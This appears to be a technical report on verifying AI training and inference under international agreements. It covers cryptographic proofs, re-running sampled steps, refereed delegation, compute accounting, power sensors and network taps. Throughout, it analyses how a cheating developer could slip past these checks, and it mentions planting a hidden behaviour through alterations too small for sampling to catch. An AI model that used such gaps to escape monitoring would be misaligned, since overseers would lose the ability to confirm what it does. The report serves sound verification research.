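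The score can also leak information. An unusually low loss on one text is a common sign that the model saw it in training, and Liang and colleagues propose using this to detect memorised data. They assume that the verifier follows the procedure but may try to learn extra information from the results. A rival state could submit a document it suspects the developer of having stolen and use the loss to judge whether the model was trained on it. An agreement could prevent this by requiring that the texts be drawn at random from a pool both sides have approved.

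Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system that combines the two approaches. The developer first proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data, and auditors can later request other calculations on the weights or the data. The first stage again requires the computation needed to prove the training.

### A blueprint for a whole training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for a developer to prove how it carried out pre-training, the long first stage that builds a model from scratch. Their paper contains a protocol, a security analysis and cost estimates, but nobody has built the system.

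1. **Commitment.** Before training, the developer publishes *H*(*H*(spec) ‖ *R*(data) ‖ *R*(*w*₀)), where *H* is a hash function, *R* is a Merkle root and ‖ joins the values together. The training specification lists every operation in a step, including rounding rules, the order of additions and the seeds for anything random. It stays private.
2. **Genesis proof.** The verifier picks random entries from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them from the committed starting weights and proves that it followed the specification. This ties the specification to code that really runs.
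3. **Published roots.** During the run, the developer hashes six tables of intermediate values in each layer at every step. It publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, in which each link depends on the one before. A device on the network also hashes the traffic between servers, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.
4. **Random challenges.** The verifier chose a secret random seed before training and published a commitment to it. After signing the last link of the chain, it opens the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
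5. **Step proofs.** For each chosen step, the developer reloads the weights it saved, repeats the calculation and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the published roots.
6. **Running limits.** Each step proof adds the step's operations to a running total and checks that the total is still under the limit set in advance.

Unlike the proofs in the fine-tuning systems, the proofs in step 5 cover the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed. A zkVM checks each multiplication and addition with about 90 equations that encode the official rounding rules. A developer could therefore keep training in the usual number formats, but it would still have to make every calculation repeatable to the last bit so that the repeated step matches the roots. The specification stays hidden, so the verifier learns little about the architecture beyond the number of layers and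 the approximate size. FlashProve, by comparison, discloses the whole design.

Limited storage restricts when the verifier can ask about a training step. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes 810 gigabytes, so the blueprint has the developer keep the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. That figure leaves out the optimiser's averages, which would make it about five times larger if stored in 32 bits. Once the developer deletes a step, it can answer questions about it only by re-running training from an earlier saved point. To avoid this, the verifier has to close and sample each window of 100 steps before the developer deletes it. A missing answer counts as a failure, and the verifier does not draw a replacement.

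### Catching a run that exceeds the limit

A developer that wants to exceed a computing limit has to hide a large amount of work, which makes the violation easier to detect. If the model's layers are wider than declared, its weights are in the wrong positions, and the verifier can detect this by opening one entry of the starting weights. If the model has extra layers, the gradients don't match the declared layers. Extra training steps produce more network traffic than the links in the chain account for.

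Extra data shows up in the inputs. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps uses batches from outside the committed dataset. Checking the inputs of *Q* random steps catches this with probability

1 − α^(−*Q*).

If a developer trained on ten times the data it declared, two checks have a 99 per cent chance of detecting this. The same chance requires seven checks if the developer used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used only 10 per cent more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a computing limit this way costs $15,000 to $25,000.

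A developer could hide most of its training by training a model in secret, committing to the result as its "starting weights" and then running a short declared training. Every step proof would be valid, but the running total would leave out the secret work. The blueprint's main security argument does not establish where the starting weights came from, and the paper leaves this to a later upgrade. One remedy would be to require random starting weights generated from a seed that both sides choose. The verifier could then check a few of the committed weights against the generator's output, and previously trained weights would fail after very few checks.

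### What the sample can miss

The security of the step proofs depends on checking 4,605 random entries in each table. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that if 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. This figure depends heavily on the 1 per cent assumption, so it is not equivalent to the guarantee of a full cryptographic proof. One of the large products in a 405-billion-parameter model has 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 33.6 million entries, and 1 per cent of those is about 336,000.

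| Wrong entries in this table | Share | Chance that 4,605 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 336,000 | 1% | All but 1 in 10^20 |
| 33,600 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 3,360 | 0.01% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.000003% | 0.014% |

A full proof would reject all four with the same near-certainty. The verifier would need about 30,000 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 3,360 wrong entries.

How much this matters depends on what the developer gains from a small error. If the developer altered 0.01 per cent of the entries in every table throughout the run, the verifier would have a 99 per cent chance of catching it after checking ten tables. An alteration confined to one table in one step would very likely go undetected. Nobody has worked out how small an alteration could still be useful, for example to plant a hidden behaviour. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an open question.

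Sampling steps has the same limit. If 1 per cent of all steps are corrupt and the verifier checks 1,000 steps, it misses all the corrupt ones about once in 23,000 attempts. If the developer slips forbidden data into only 100 of 100,000 steps, the chance of catching it falls to 63 per cent, and for a single step it is 1 per cent. The paper's security analysis describes the method as "detection-grade".

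### Two estimates of the overhead

Baker and colleagues estimate that a zero-knowledge proof of training costs about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, which would be $50 trillion for a $100 million run. The blueprint's promised overhead is 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million for the same run.

The two figures measure different things. The 2 to 10 per cent covers the work the developer does during the run. Making the arithmetic repeatable accounts for 1.6 to 8.2 per cent of the training cost and hashing the intermediate values for 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The proofs are a separate item, priced at about $326,000 for this mixture of challenges over 100,000 steps:

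| Challenge | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | $140,000 |

The method needs little computation because it leaves almost everything unproved. Proving every entry of the product described above would take about 5 × 10^13 equations, while proving 4,605 entries takes about 7 × 10^9, some 7,300 times fewer. The paper reports a reduction of about 82,000 times for a whole step, but the dimensions it lists imply closer to 8,500. The method reduces the work further by proving only a few steps in full.

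Without sampling, the blueprint would take far more computation than the estimate from Baker and colleagues. It assumes that one chip can prove a million equations a second, enough to cover about 11,000 multiply-adds. An H100 performs more than 100 trillion multiply-adds a second in training, so a complete proof would take roughly ten billion times as long as the training. Sum-checks would greatly reduce that time, but they need exact arithmetic, which the blueprint does not use because it is designed to prove what the chips actually computed.

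The two overhead estimates are compatible because Baker and colleagues' higher figure is closer to the overhead of proving everything, while the blueprint's lower figure is for an audit that catches widespread cheating. The ten full-step proofs in the blueprint's budget would catch a run with 1 per cent corrupt steps only about one time in ten. Using 500 to 1,000 random full-step challenges would give more certainty, but would cost $7 million to $14 million and roughly double the overhead. The cheaper challenges reach many more steps, but each checks only one operation or a few layers, so they work best when the verifier knows where to aim them. To detect undeclared data, it should aim them at the inputs.

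Even a full-step proof may cover only a small part of a training step, because the quoted price assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 405 billion parameters processes about 16 trillion tokens, or about 160 million in each of 100,000 steps. A proof at the quoted price would then cover about 1/76,000 of a step, and the verifier would also have to sample which slices of the step to check.

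Most of the figures behind the 2 to 10 per cent are also estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of repeatable arithmetic on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on eight chips. The overhead was 1.6 per cent for inputs of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent for 8,192, so it would probably be higher for longer inputs. Large runs also split single layers across the chips in one server. The repeatable settings for that kind of communication reduce bandwidth by at least 64 per cent, and nobody has tested how this affects a complete run.

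### The thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. The 36-month estimate assumes coordinated progress on thirteen open problems.

| Area | What remains to be solved |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for checking floating-point matrix products; fewer equations per multiply-add; a proof of backpropagation |
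| Repeatable arithmetic | Fast attention calculations that always round the same way; support for different makes of chip |
| Independent records | An open network device that hashes 400 gigabits a second; a fixed mapping from network traffic to the model's data; a record of traffic inside each server; a way to tell hardware faults from cheating |
| Wider coverage | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; runs spread over several data centres |
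| Tools | Software that turns ordinary training code into the specification |

They consider the proof of backpropagation the riskiest of these, because failure there would force them to redesign the protocol. In one place, the paper claims that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million parameters, but VeriLoRA proves the backward pass through models of up to 13 billion parameters, and VeriDP handles gradients for networks of up to 11.2 million. The paper itself describes VeriLoRA, along with zkDL, which proves training for image networks with tens of millions of parameters.

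The paper also makes a narrower claim, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The systems above are consistent with this. VeriLoRA converts the model to whole numbers and updates only the small added matrices, while the systems that update every weight handle much smaller networks, none of them language models. The open problem is therefore to combine full updates, a language model and the arithmetic of real chips in one proof. The paper sets a modest target of a million parameters, with gradients that match the chip's to the last bit.

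Research on sum-checks that tolerate rounding, including work by Das and colleagues, might supply the shortcut for matrix products. By the blueprint's estimate, that shortcut would cut the main computational overhead by a factor of 10 to 100. Developers could also avoid the rounding problem by training in 8-bit whole numbers, which would let the verifier use Freivalds' test directly. According to the blueprint, no frontier model is known to have been pre-trained this way.

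Hardware faults could make an honest developer fail the check. Chips produce a wrong result without reporting an error about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use, so a run of ten million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 of these faults. When the developer repeats an affected step, the fault does not recur, so the new values do not match the published roots. If the faults fell in different steps of a 100,000-step run, a sample of 1,000 full steps would include about one to ten of them. The verifier needs a rule for excusing these failures, and a cheating developer would try to make its changes look like faults.

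The blueprint also leaves out much of how developers now build their strongest models. It covers dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and acknowledges that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning increasingly matter at the frontier. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so a proof has to show that the model produced those answers and that the scoring was honest. The blueprint suggests starting with tasks such as mathematics and code, where a fixed program can score the answers. If another model does the scoring, the developer would have to prove how it trained that model as well.

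## When is it enough to re-run part of the work?

A verifier who can check a computation by running all or part of it again does not need a proof of it. This re-execution costs far less than proving. Repeating one step of a $100 million training run with 100,000 steps costs about $1,000. In the blueprint for proving a whole training run, a proof for only 2,048 tokens costs about $14,000, and a large run processes far more tokens than that in one step.

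Whoever re-runs the step needs the weights, data and code, which the developer wants to keep secret. Re-execution therefore replaces some of the mathematics of a proof with trust in a person, a machine or another company.

### Keeping a transcript of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that anyone who trains a model keep a transcript of the run. The transcript is meant to settle disputes about who owns a model and to check the work of contractors hired to train one. It holds the weights after every *k* steps, a list of the examples in each batch, a hash of each batch, and settings such as the size of the updates.

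To check a segment, the verifier loads the saved weights *W*ₜ, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded batches and arrives at weights *W*′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

distance(*W*′ₜ₊ₖ, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between chips, and the verifier has to set it in advance for each kind of model and hardware. Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few updates.

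For each pass through the data, the verifier re-runs a fixed number of segments, choosing those in which the weights moved furthest. Honest training mostly moves the weights a little at a time, while a forger who strings together unrelated sets of weights will probably leave a large jump somewhere. If each pass has 100,000 steps and the verifier repeats ten segments of 100 steps, it re-runs 1 per cent of the training.

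Later work showed that a dishonest trainer can forge such transcripts. A developer under an agreement would also be a harder opponent than the thief Jia and colleagues had in mind, who wants to claim a model without paying to train one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that the developer knows the true transcript and might pay double the cost of the run to conceal a violation.

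### Testing what the model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for checks that would work against such a developer. They call the goal a proof of training data. One of their defences is to make the developer commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Because the developer can then choose neither, it is much harder to invent another training history that ends in the same weights.

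Their other defence relies on a habit of language models. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text better than similar texts it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation of a text *d* by a model with weights *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on *d*.

In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters, memorisation of a text was on average highest in the first weights saved after the model trained on it. The effect was clearer in the larger Pythia model.

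A verifier can use this to estimate how much of the declared data a developer skipped. For each text, it measures how far *M* rose between one set of saved weights and the next. It then finds the cutoff below which a tenth of the rises for unseen texts fall. Few texts that the model trained on will fall below this cutoff, but about a tenth of skipped texts will, because they behave like unseen ones. If 4 per cent of the declared texts fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 40 per cent of them, since a tenth of any larger share would be more than 4 per cent.

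These checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run. They need only a sample of the texts, so the verifier can apply them to every segment and re-run only the suspicious ones.

However, the calculation above catches a developer that claims data it did not use, while a developer that trains on forbidden data would leave that data out of its declaration. Re-running a segment would expose a large undeclared addition, because the declared data alone would produce different weights, but the effect of a small addition might fall within the tolerance δ. Choi and colleagues accept that any efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, and they call their methods heuristic. Their methods also require the developer to show the verifier its data and weights and trust the verifier to keep them safe, which a rival state acting as verifier could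 hardly ask.

### A cluster that both sides trust

Shavit's proposal addresses both this secrecy problem and the question of whether a transcript matches what the chips did. It has four steps.

1. **Snapshots.** Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It records a hash of the copy where only the firmware can write. If the developer knew the moment in advance, it could load harmless weights just beforehand.
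2. **Transcripts.** The developer keeps the data, settings and intermediate weights of every run and gives the verifier hashes of them.
3. **Inspections.** Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes. If the developer does not want inspectors in its data centre, it can send the chips to a neutral site.
4. **Re-runs.** For each snapshot, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights, and the two sides repeat parts of it.

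The data, the settings and the seed almost entirely determine the millions or billions of numbers in a snapshot. Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer could not find a different legitimate run that ends in the same numbers, but leaves a secure method of checking this to future work.

A verifier needs more inspections to catch smaller runs, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. Shavit's formula assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. For a company with 100,000 H100 chips, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reached twice a limit of 10^25 operations within a month of the run's end. With a limit of 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly the size of GPT-3's training, the verifier would need about 24,000 inspections a year.

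The re-runs would happen on a cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer loads its secrets, and the cluster hashes them and compares the results with the hashes the verifier already holds. It then repeats the chosen steps and reports only "passed" or "failed". A neutral third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could guard it together.

Both sides need to trust this cluster, as they do the information barrier around a warhead. Either side can safely test it by loading a public model and a deliberately false transcript, whereas testing a warhead inspection with a fake is not safe. Such tests would still miss a hidden fault that only a particular input triggers.

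The cluster's size limits how much of a run it can check. If a run uses 16,384 chips, a cluster of 164 similar chips needs as long as the whole run to repeat 1 per cent of it. Repeating 100 steps out of 100,000 would take a tenth of the run's duration and, if 1 per cent of the run's steps are bad, give a 63 per cent chance of hitting at least one. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building trusted clusters among the open challenges, along with tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-runs.

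The snapshots also leave a gap, because chips do work other than training, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to tell the two apart. Until someone finds one, the developer would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Two parties and a referee

If several companies run the same job, a client can accept the majority's answer if most of them are honest. Refereed delegation requires only one honest company. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) credits the technique to 2013 work by Canetti and colleagues.

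Suppose two parties run the same million-step training job and report different final weights. A referee asks both for a hash of their weights after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee then asks about the middle of that half. Each round halves the stretch in dispute, and since 2^20 is about 1.05 million, 20 rounds reduce it to a single step. The parties agree on the weights before that step but not after it. The referee repeats the step to check their results, at least one of which must be wrong.

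An honest party always wins, because its answer is correct at whichever step the referee checks. But if both parties cheat in the same way, no dispute arises, and if they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result.

Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, built Verde to make this practical for neural networks. Hashing the weights and the optimiser's averages of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, so hashing them after each of a million steps would take 174 days on one such processor. In Verde, each party saves only a small number of checkpoints, say 100, and sends all the hashes at once. The parties then re-run the disputed segment with 100 finer checkpoints, and repeat the process on the smaller segment still in dispute. Because 100³ is a million, finding the disputed step takes three rounds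 instead of 20, and each party repeats only about 1 per cent of its work. Storing 100 copies of the model's weights takes a few terabytes.

Verde then has each party hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, in the disputed step. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs differ. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

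All this assumes that two honest parties get identical results, but rounding normally makes results differ between chips. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions on every chip it supports. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30 per cent, but training or running a Llama model with a billion parameters took about 60 per cent longer. If two parties each do the job this way, they use about 3.2 times the computing time of one ordinary run. The Verde paper compares this with a factor of at least 10,000 for cryptographic proofs. FlashProve has since narrowed the gap for inference, but proving training still takes at least a thousand times as much computation as the training itself.

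The second party would be hard to find under an AI agreement. It needs the developer's data and code, and enough chips to repeat the run. A friendly company in the same country might keep the secrets, but the other government would suspect it of covering up a violation. A company from the rival country would be eager to report a violation, so the developer would never give it the model.

Two sealed machines in one guarded room, one built by each state, might fill the two roles. The verifier could then trust at least its own machine, but the developer would have to be sure that the rival's machine could not leak anything from the room.

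### Replaying a model's answers

Re-execution takes much less computation for checking which model wrote a reply than for checking training. The verifier runs the approved model on the recorded prompt and reply and checks whether it would have chosen the same tokens. Rounding differences would make even honest providers fail an exact comparison, so the verifier has to test whether the disagreement is larger than rounding could cause.

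Suppose a replay disagrees with an honest provider's text at 1 per cent of tokens and with a slightly cheaper model's text at 1.5 per cent. A sample of 500 tokens would contain about 5 disagreements in the first case and 7 or 8 in the second, and random variation of about 2 would hide the difference. In 10,000 tokens, the counts would be about 100 and 150, with random variation of only 10 to 12.

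*DiFR* (2025) reports that its token-based test reliably detects a wrongly configured model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The provider need not send extra data, but both sides must use the same random seed. Because the test evaluates the batch as a whole, it could miss a few substituted replies among thousands of honest ones. A second test, based on activations (the values inside the network), does not need the seed and can detect subtle changes, such as slightly coarser rounding of the weights, from as little as one token.

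Replaying ten thousand tokens, or about ten of the requests that Anthropic used to measure FlashProve, would take a little over a second of chip time at the speeds measured there, and proving them about 90 seconds. The verifier needs the weights for a replay, so if the weights are secret, the replay has to take place on a trusted cluster. That cluster could be small, since eight chips are enough to run Llama 4 Maverick.

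### Lighter proofs of inference

Anchuri and colleagues designed a check for a verifier who has only a commitment to the weights. The server publishes a Merkle root of all the activations from its calculation. The verifier picks one number in the output at random, and the server opens that number, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The verifier then checks that

*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ),

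where *a*ⱼ is the chosen number, *a*ᵢ are the activations that feed into it, *w*ᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is the curved function applied between layers. It then picks one of those activations and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt. A check at one random place would often miss a substitute model, because related models differ mainly in their later layers. The path runs back to the prompt because that is the one part the server cannot alter.

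For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof, about 67,000 times as long. The faster method's proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes against zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, but the verifier checks it in 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds.

Anchuri and colleagues tried the method on 25 short texts with the base and chat versions of the model, and the two versions differed measurably on every path they tested. They also tried to forge activations for the chat model by numerical optimisation, but none of the forgeries came close to passing on any of about 3.5 million paths.

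The guarantee is much weaker against a server that alters the calculation in only a few places. If it changes one value in a layer of 4,096, a single path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change, and the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Nobody has yet shown that the method is sound against every way of cheating.

It also reveals the model's weights. Each path reveals up to about 800,000 of them, so 9,000 paths could reveal as many weights as the model contains, counting repeats. An inspectorate that checked 300 replies a day, with one path each, would reach 9,000 paths in a month. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero-knowledge but have not built it.

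*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that hide the user's prompt from the provider. One of these, secure multi-party computation, splits a calculation among several computers so that none of them can read the prompt. The user adds three test tokens at random positions and compares the model's scores for them with scores a trusted party computed in advance. The provider cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it has to use the right model for every token.

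The test clearly distinguished a model from altered versions of it. When Pal and colleagues ran the same model in batches of different sizes, the distance between its scores was at most 10.9. The distance was at least 471 after a single step of fine-tuning on one text, and at least 3,499 when the weights were stored in 8 bits. The researchers recommend rejecting any result above a threshold of 15 to 20.

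A provider could still skip some of the work. If it leaves out one random token from a 100-token prompt with three test tokens, it passes 97 per cent of the time. A second version therefore mixes one of 100 hidden signals into every token of the prompt, and a small program recovers the signal from the model's output with about 99 per cent accuracy. If errors were independent, an honest provider would get all 128 tokens of a prompt right only 28 per cent of the time, so a user would have to allow for some errors, which makes cheating easier.

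This second version took 22 seconds to produce one token of a reply from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 370 for zkLLM. FlashProve has since averaged about nine seconds for each 1,024-token request, on a newer chip and with a much larger model, so this method is probably no longer faster. It still keeps the prompt private, which FlashProve does not. But it assumes that the weights are public and that the computers sharing the calculation do not all collude, so it is better suited to a customer renting computing power than to an inspectorate checking a secret model.

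For an agreement that covers secret models, the main choices compare as follows.

| Method | Computing cost | Secrecy | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample on a shared cluster | About 1% of a training run to repeat 1% of its steps | Weights, data and code enter the cluster | Whoever built and guards the cluster, both for honest results and for secrecy |
| Refereed delegation | About 3.2 times the job with two parties | The second party holds everything, and the referee has the data | At least one party to run the job honestly, and all of them to keep the secrets |
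| SNARK | 72 to 94 times the job for FlashProve's replies, about 1,000 times for a fine-tuning step | The weights stay with the developer if the proof is zero-knowledge | Nobody who runs the job, only the cryptographic assumptions and the proof checker |

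## How would inspectors find computing that nobody declared?

Proofs, replays and re-runs all start from something the developer hands over, such as a commitment, a log or a transcript, so they don't cover work that the developer leaves out. A developer could prove every step of a small licensed training run while carrying out a much larger, undeclared run in the next hall. The proof checker would accept all the proofs, because every statement is true.

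A proof shows that certain numbers satisfy certain equations, and anyone who has the numbers can generate it later on any computer. It cannot show that a particular data center produced those numbers, or what else the chips there did that week, so the blueprint for proving a whole training run adds a device that hashes network traffic.

### Where proofs help

Proofs could help with three of the four checks that Baker and colleagues want the verifier to make.

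| Check | What a proof can contribute |
|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs came from the stated computation | Proofs of inference and, for small models, proofs of training |
| Declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires | Test scores and limits on data or operations, if someone can write the rule as a formula |
| Known data centres did nothing else | A reliable figure for the declared work, to compare with the total |
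| No hidden data centres exist | Nothing |

A developer that wants to cheat will pick the check that is easiest to get past, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification system as about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose the verifier would catch 99 per cent of violations in the first three checks but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres. A developer that cheats by hiding a data centre then has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, which better proofs would not raise.

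Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which should be able to cover all four checks alone. Cryptography could improve some of them. For example, the layer built on power sensors also needs a trusted cluster to re-run parts of the declared work. Proofs of training could replace those re-runs if they become efficient enough, but they could not replace the sensors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven rely on inspectors at the site, and four include proofs of training.

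### Accounting for chip time

In compute accounting, inspectors compare the total computing that a data centre's chips did with the amount the declared work explains. The difference is the most computing the developer could have hidden there. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, data or staff, because high-end AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space.

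Suppose inspectors watch 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and the declared work explains 92 per cent of that time. The other 8 per cent is 72,000 chip-days. Assume that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and that real work reaches 30 per cent of the peak. The unexplained time then has room for

72,000 × 86,400 × 0.3 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations.

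This is about a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so on these assumptions the inspectors can rule out a hidden run at the threshold at this site. They cannot rule out a run the size of GPT-3's, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations, because six such runs would fit in the gap. To rule out one, they would have to account for all but 1.3 per cent of the chips' time.

The 30 per cent figure is also an assumption. Baker and colleagues estimate that AI chips run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of peak, depending on the work and how well engineers tune it. Someone hiding work would tune it carefully, so a cautious verifier would assume a high figure.

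| Chips | Days | Unexplained time | Room for hidden operations at 30% of peak | At 90% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 8% | 1.9 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 365 | 8% | 7.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 8% | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 1% | 2.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |

The same percentage of unexplained time can hide more computing in a larger data centre and over a longer period. The verifier also has to add up the unexplained time across sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together.

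### How much time should the declared work have taken?

Counting chip-hours is fairly easy, since an electricity meter on each server shows when it is running. It is harder to say how many of those hours the declared work explains. Baker and colleagues describe three methods. The simplest uses the formula

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation),

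where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose the verifier assumes 50 per cent, which developers already commonly reach in training. A developer that honestly managed only 30 per cent can then explain just three-fifths of its hours and looks like a cheat. If the verifier assumes 30 per cent instead, a developer that reaches 50 can finish the declared work in three-fifths of the time and use the rest in secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume an efficient figure and give slower developers technical help to reach it.

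Another method estimates the chips' computing rate by multiplying their power use by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That ratio changes with the type of operation, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, training throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. An unexplained variation of that size would be enough to produce the 1 per cent gap in the last row of the table.

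The remaining method checks whether the detailed pattern of power use matches what the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater might compress a job so that it keeps its power pattern but takes fewer chip-hours.

A developer could also declare work that its chips never did. It might list one job twice, put useless calculations in its code and skip them, or serve stored answers as if a model had just computed them. Proofs offer little protection here because a proof about a stored answer is as valid as a proof about a fresh one. The verifier would need to search for duplicates and padded code, and limit how much of either it accepts.

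### Power sensors and network taps

Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest basis for checking an adversary, because software can reach them through the chip's firmware and Nvidia built them for debugging. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) raises the same objection to any measurement taken on chips that the operator controls. The verifier therefore needs a physical device that the operator does not control, such as a power sensor or a network tap.

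A power sensor shows when chips are busy, but not directly what they are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. They worked with cooperative data centres, but nobody had systematically tested them against an operator that disguises its work. Ansari also found no published rate of false alarms for spotting training from power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses more relevant data, recordings of the current flowing into Nvidia H200 chips, some with training hidden inside declared inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives a formula for the most hidden computing that a given power record allows, without trying to identify the work. Accounting needs that upper limit.

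A network tap copies the data passing between chips or servers. Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients at every step, so this traffic can expose a false declaration. Baker and colleagues estimate the traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Traffic between chips inside a server is about ten times faster and often uses proprietary links that manufacturers would have to redesign to fit a tap.

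Because a tap cannot store everything, it has to sample the traffic or compress it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that hashes and timestamps the data entering and leaving a cluster. If the device turned each megabyte into a 32-byte hash, 100 gigabytes a second would shrink to about 3 megabytes a second, or 280 gigabytes a day. The developer would keep the original data and hand over any part the verifier requested, and the verifier would compare it with the hashes to detect any substitution. The device covers only known clusters, and it cannot show whether the recorded work was permitted, which takes a proof or a re-run.

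According to Baker and colleagues, confirming from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program is still an unsolved problem. Encryption makes it harder, because the operator has to share the decryption keys, at least with a computer that both sides have secured. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya also treats encrypted traffic as a separate challenge.

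Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of interpreting it. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly within the group but only very slowly with the outside. The slow link could carry written replies but not gradients. At one megabyte a second, sending one full set of gradients for a 405-billion-parameter model would take more than nine days, and the chips would have to do this at every training step. The inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not have to see any code. Each group could still train a smaller model by itself, since 128 chips running at 30 per cent of peak could perform about 3 × 10^23 operations in 90 days.

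### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement about the code it runs. When the machine starts, a security component hashes each stage of its software and signs the result with a key that should never leave the hardware. An outsider who trusts the key can compare the hash with that of the approved software. Encryption protects the data in memory from other programs on the machine.

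Such an environment could run the verifier's test on the developer's weights without either side seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues also describe a use that no proof can match. Each chip would sign a certificate for every job it runs and store a count of certificates that can only increase. If the developer deleted a certificate, the count would exceed the number of certificates left, so the chips would provide evidence that they ran no other jobs.

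According to Xia and colleagues, these environments are fast but require trust in the chip's vendor and in how the vendor built them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that requires trust in other parties too. A small program decrypts the weights and the user's text and passes them to the AI chip. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only after checking the signed hash, so whoever runs that server decides which machines count as trusted. Because the technology for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet mature, Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for the physical security of the building and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

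A company can reasonably trust its cloud provider to this extent. But under an agreement between rival states, the government that the verifier suspects may control the building and the provider.

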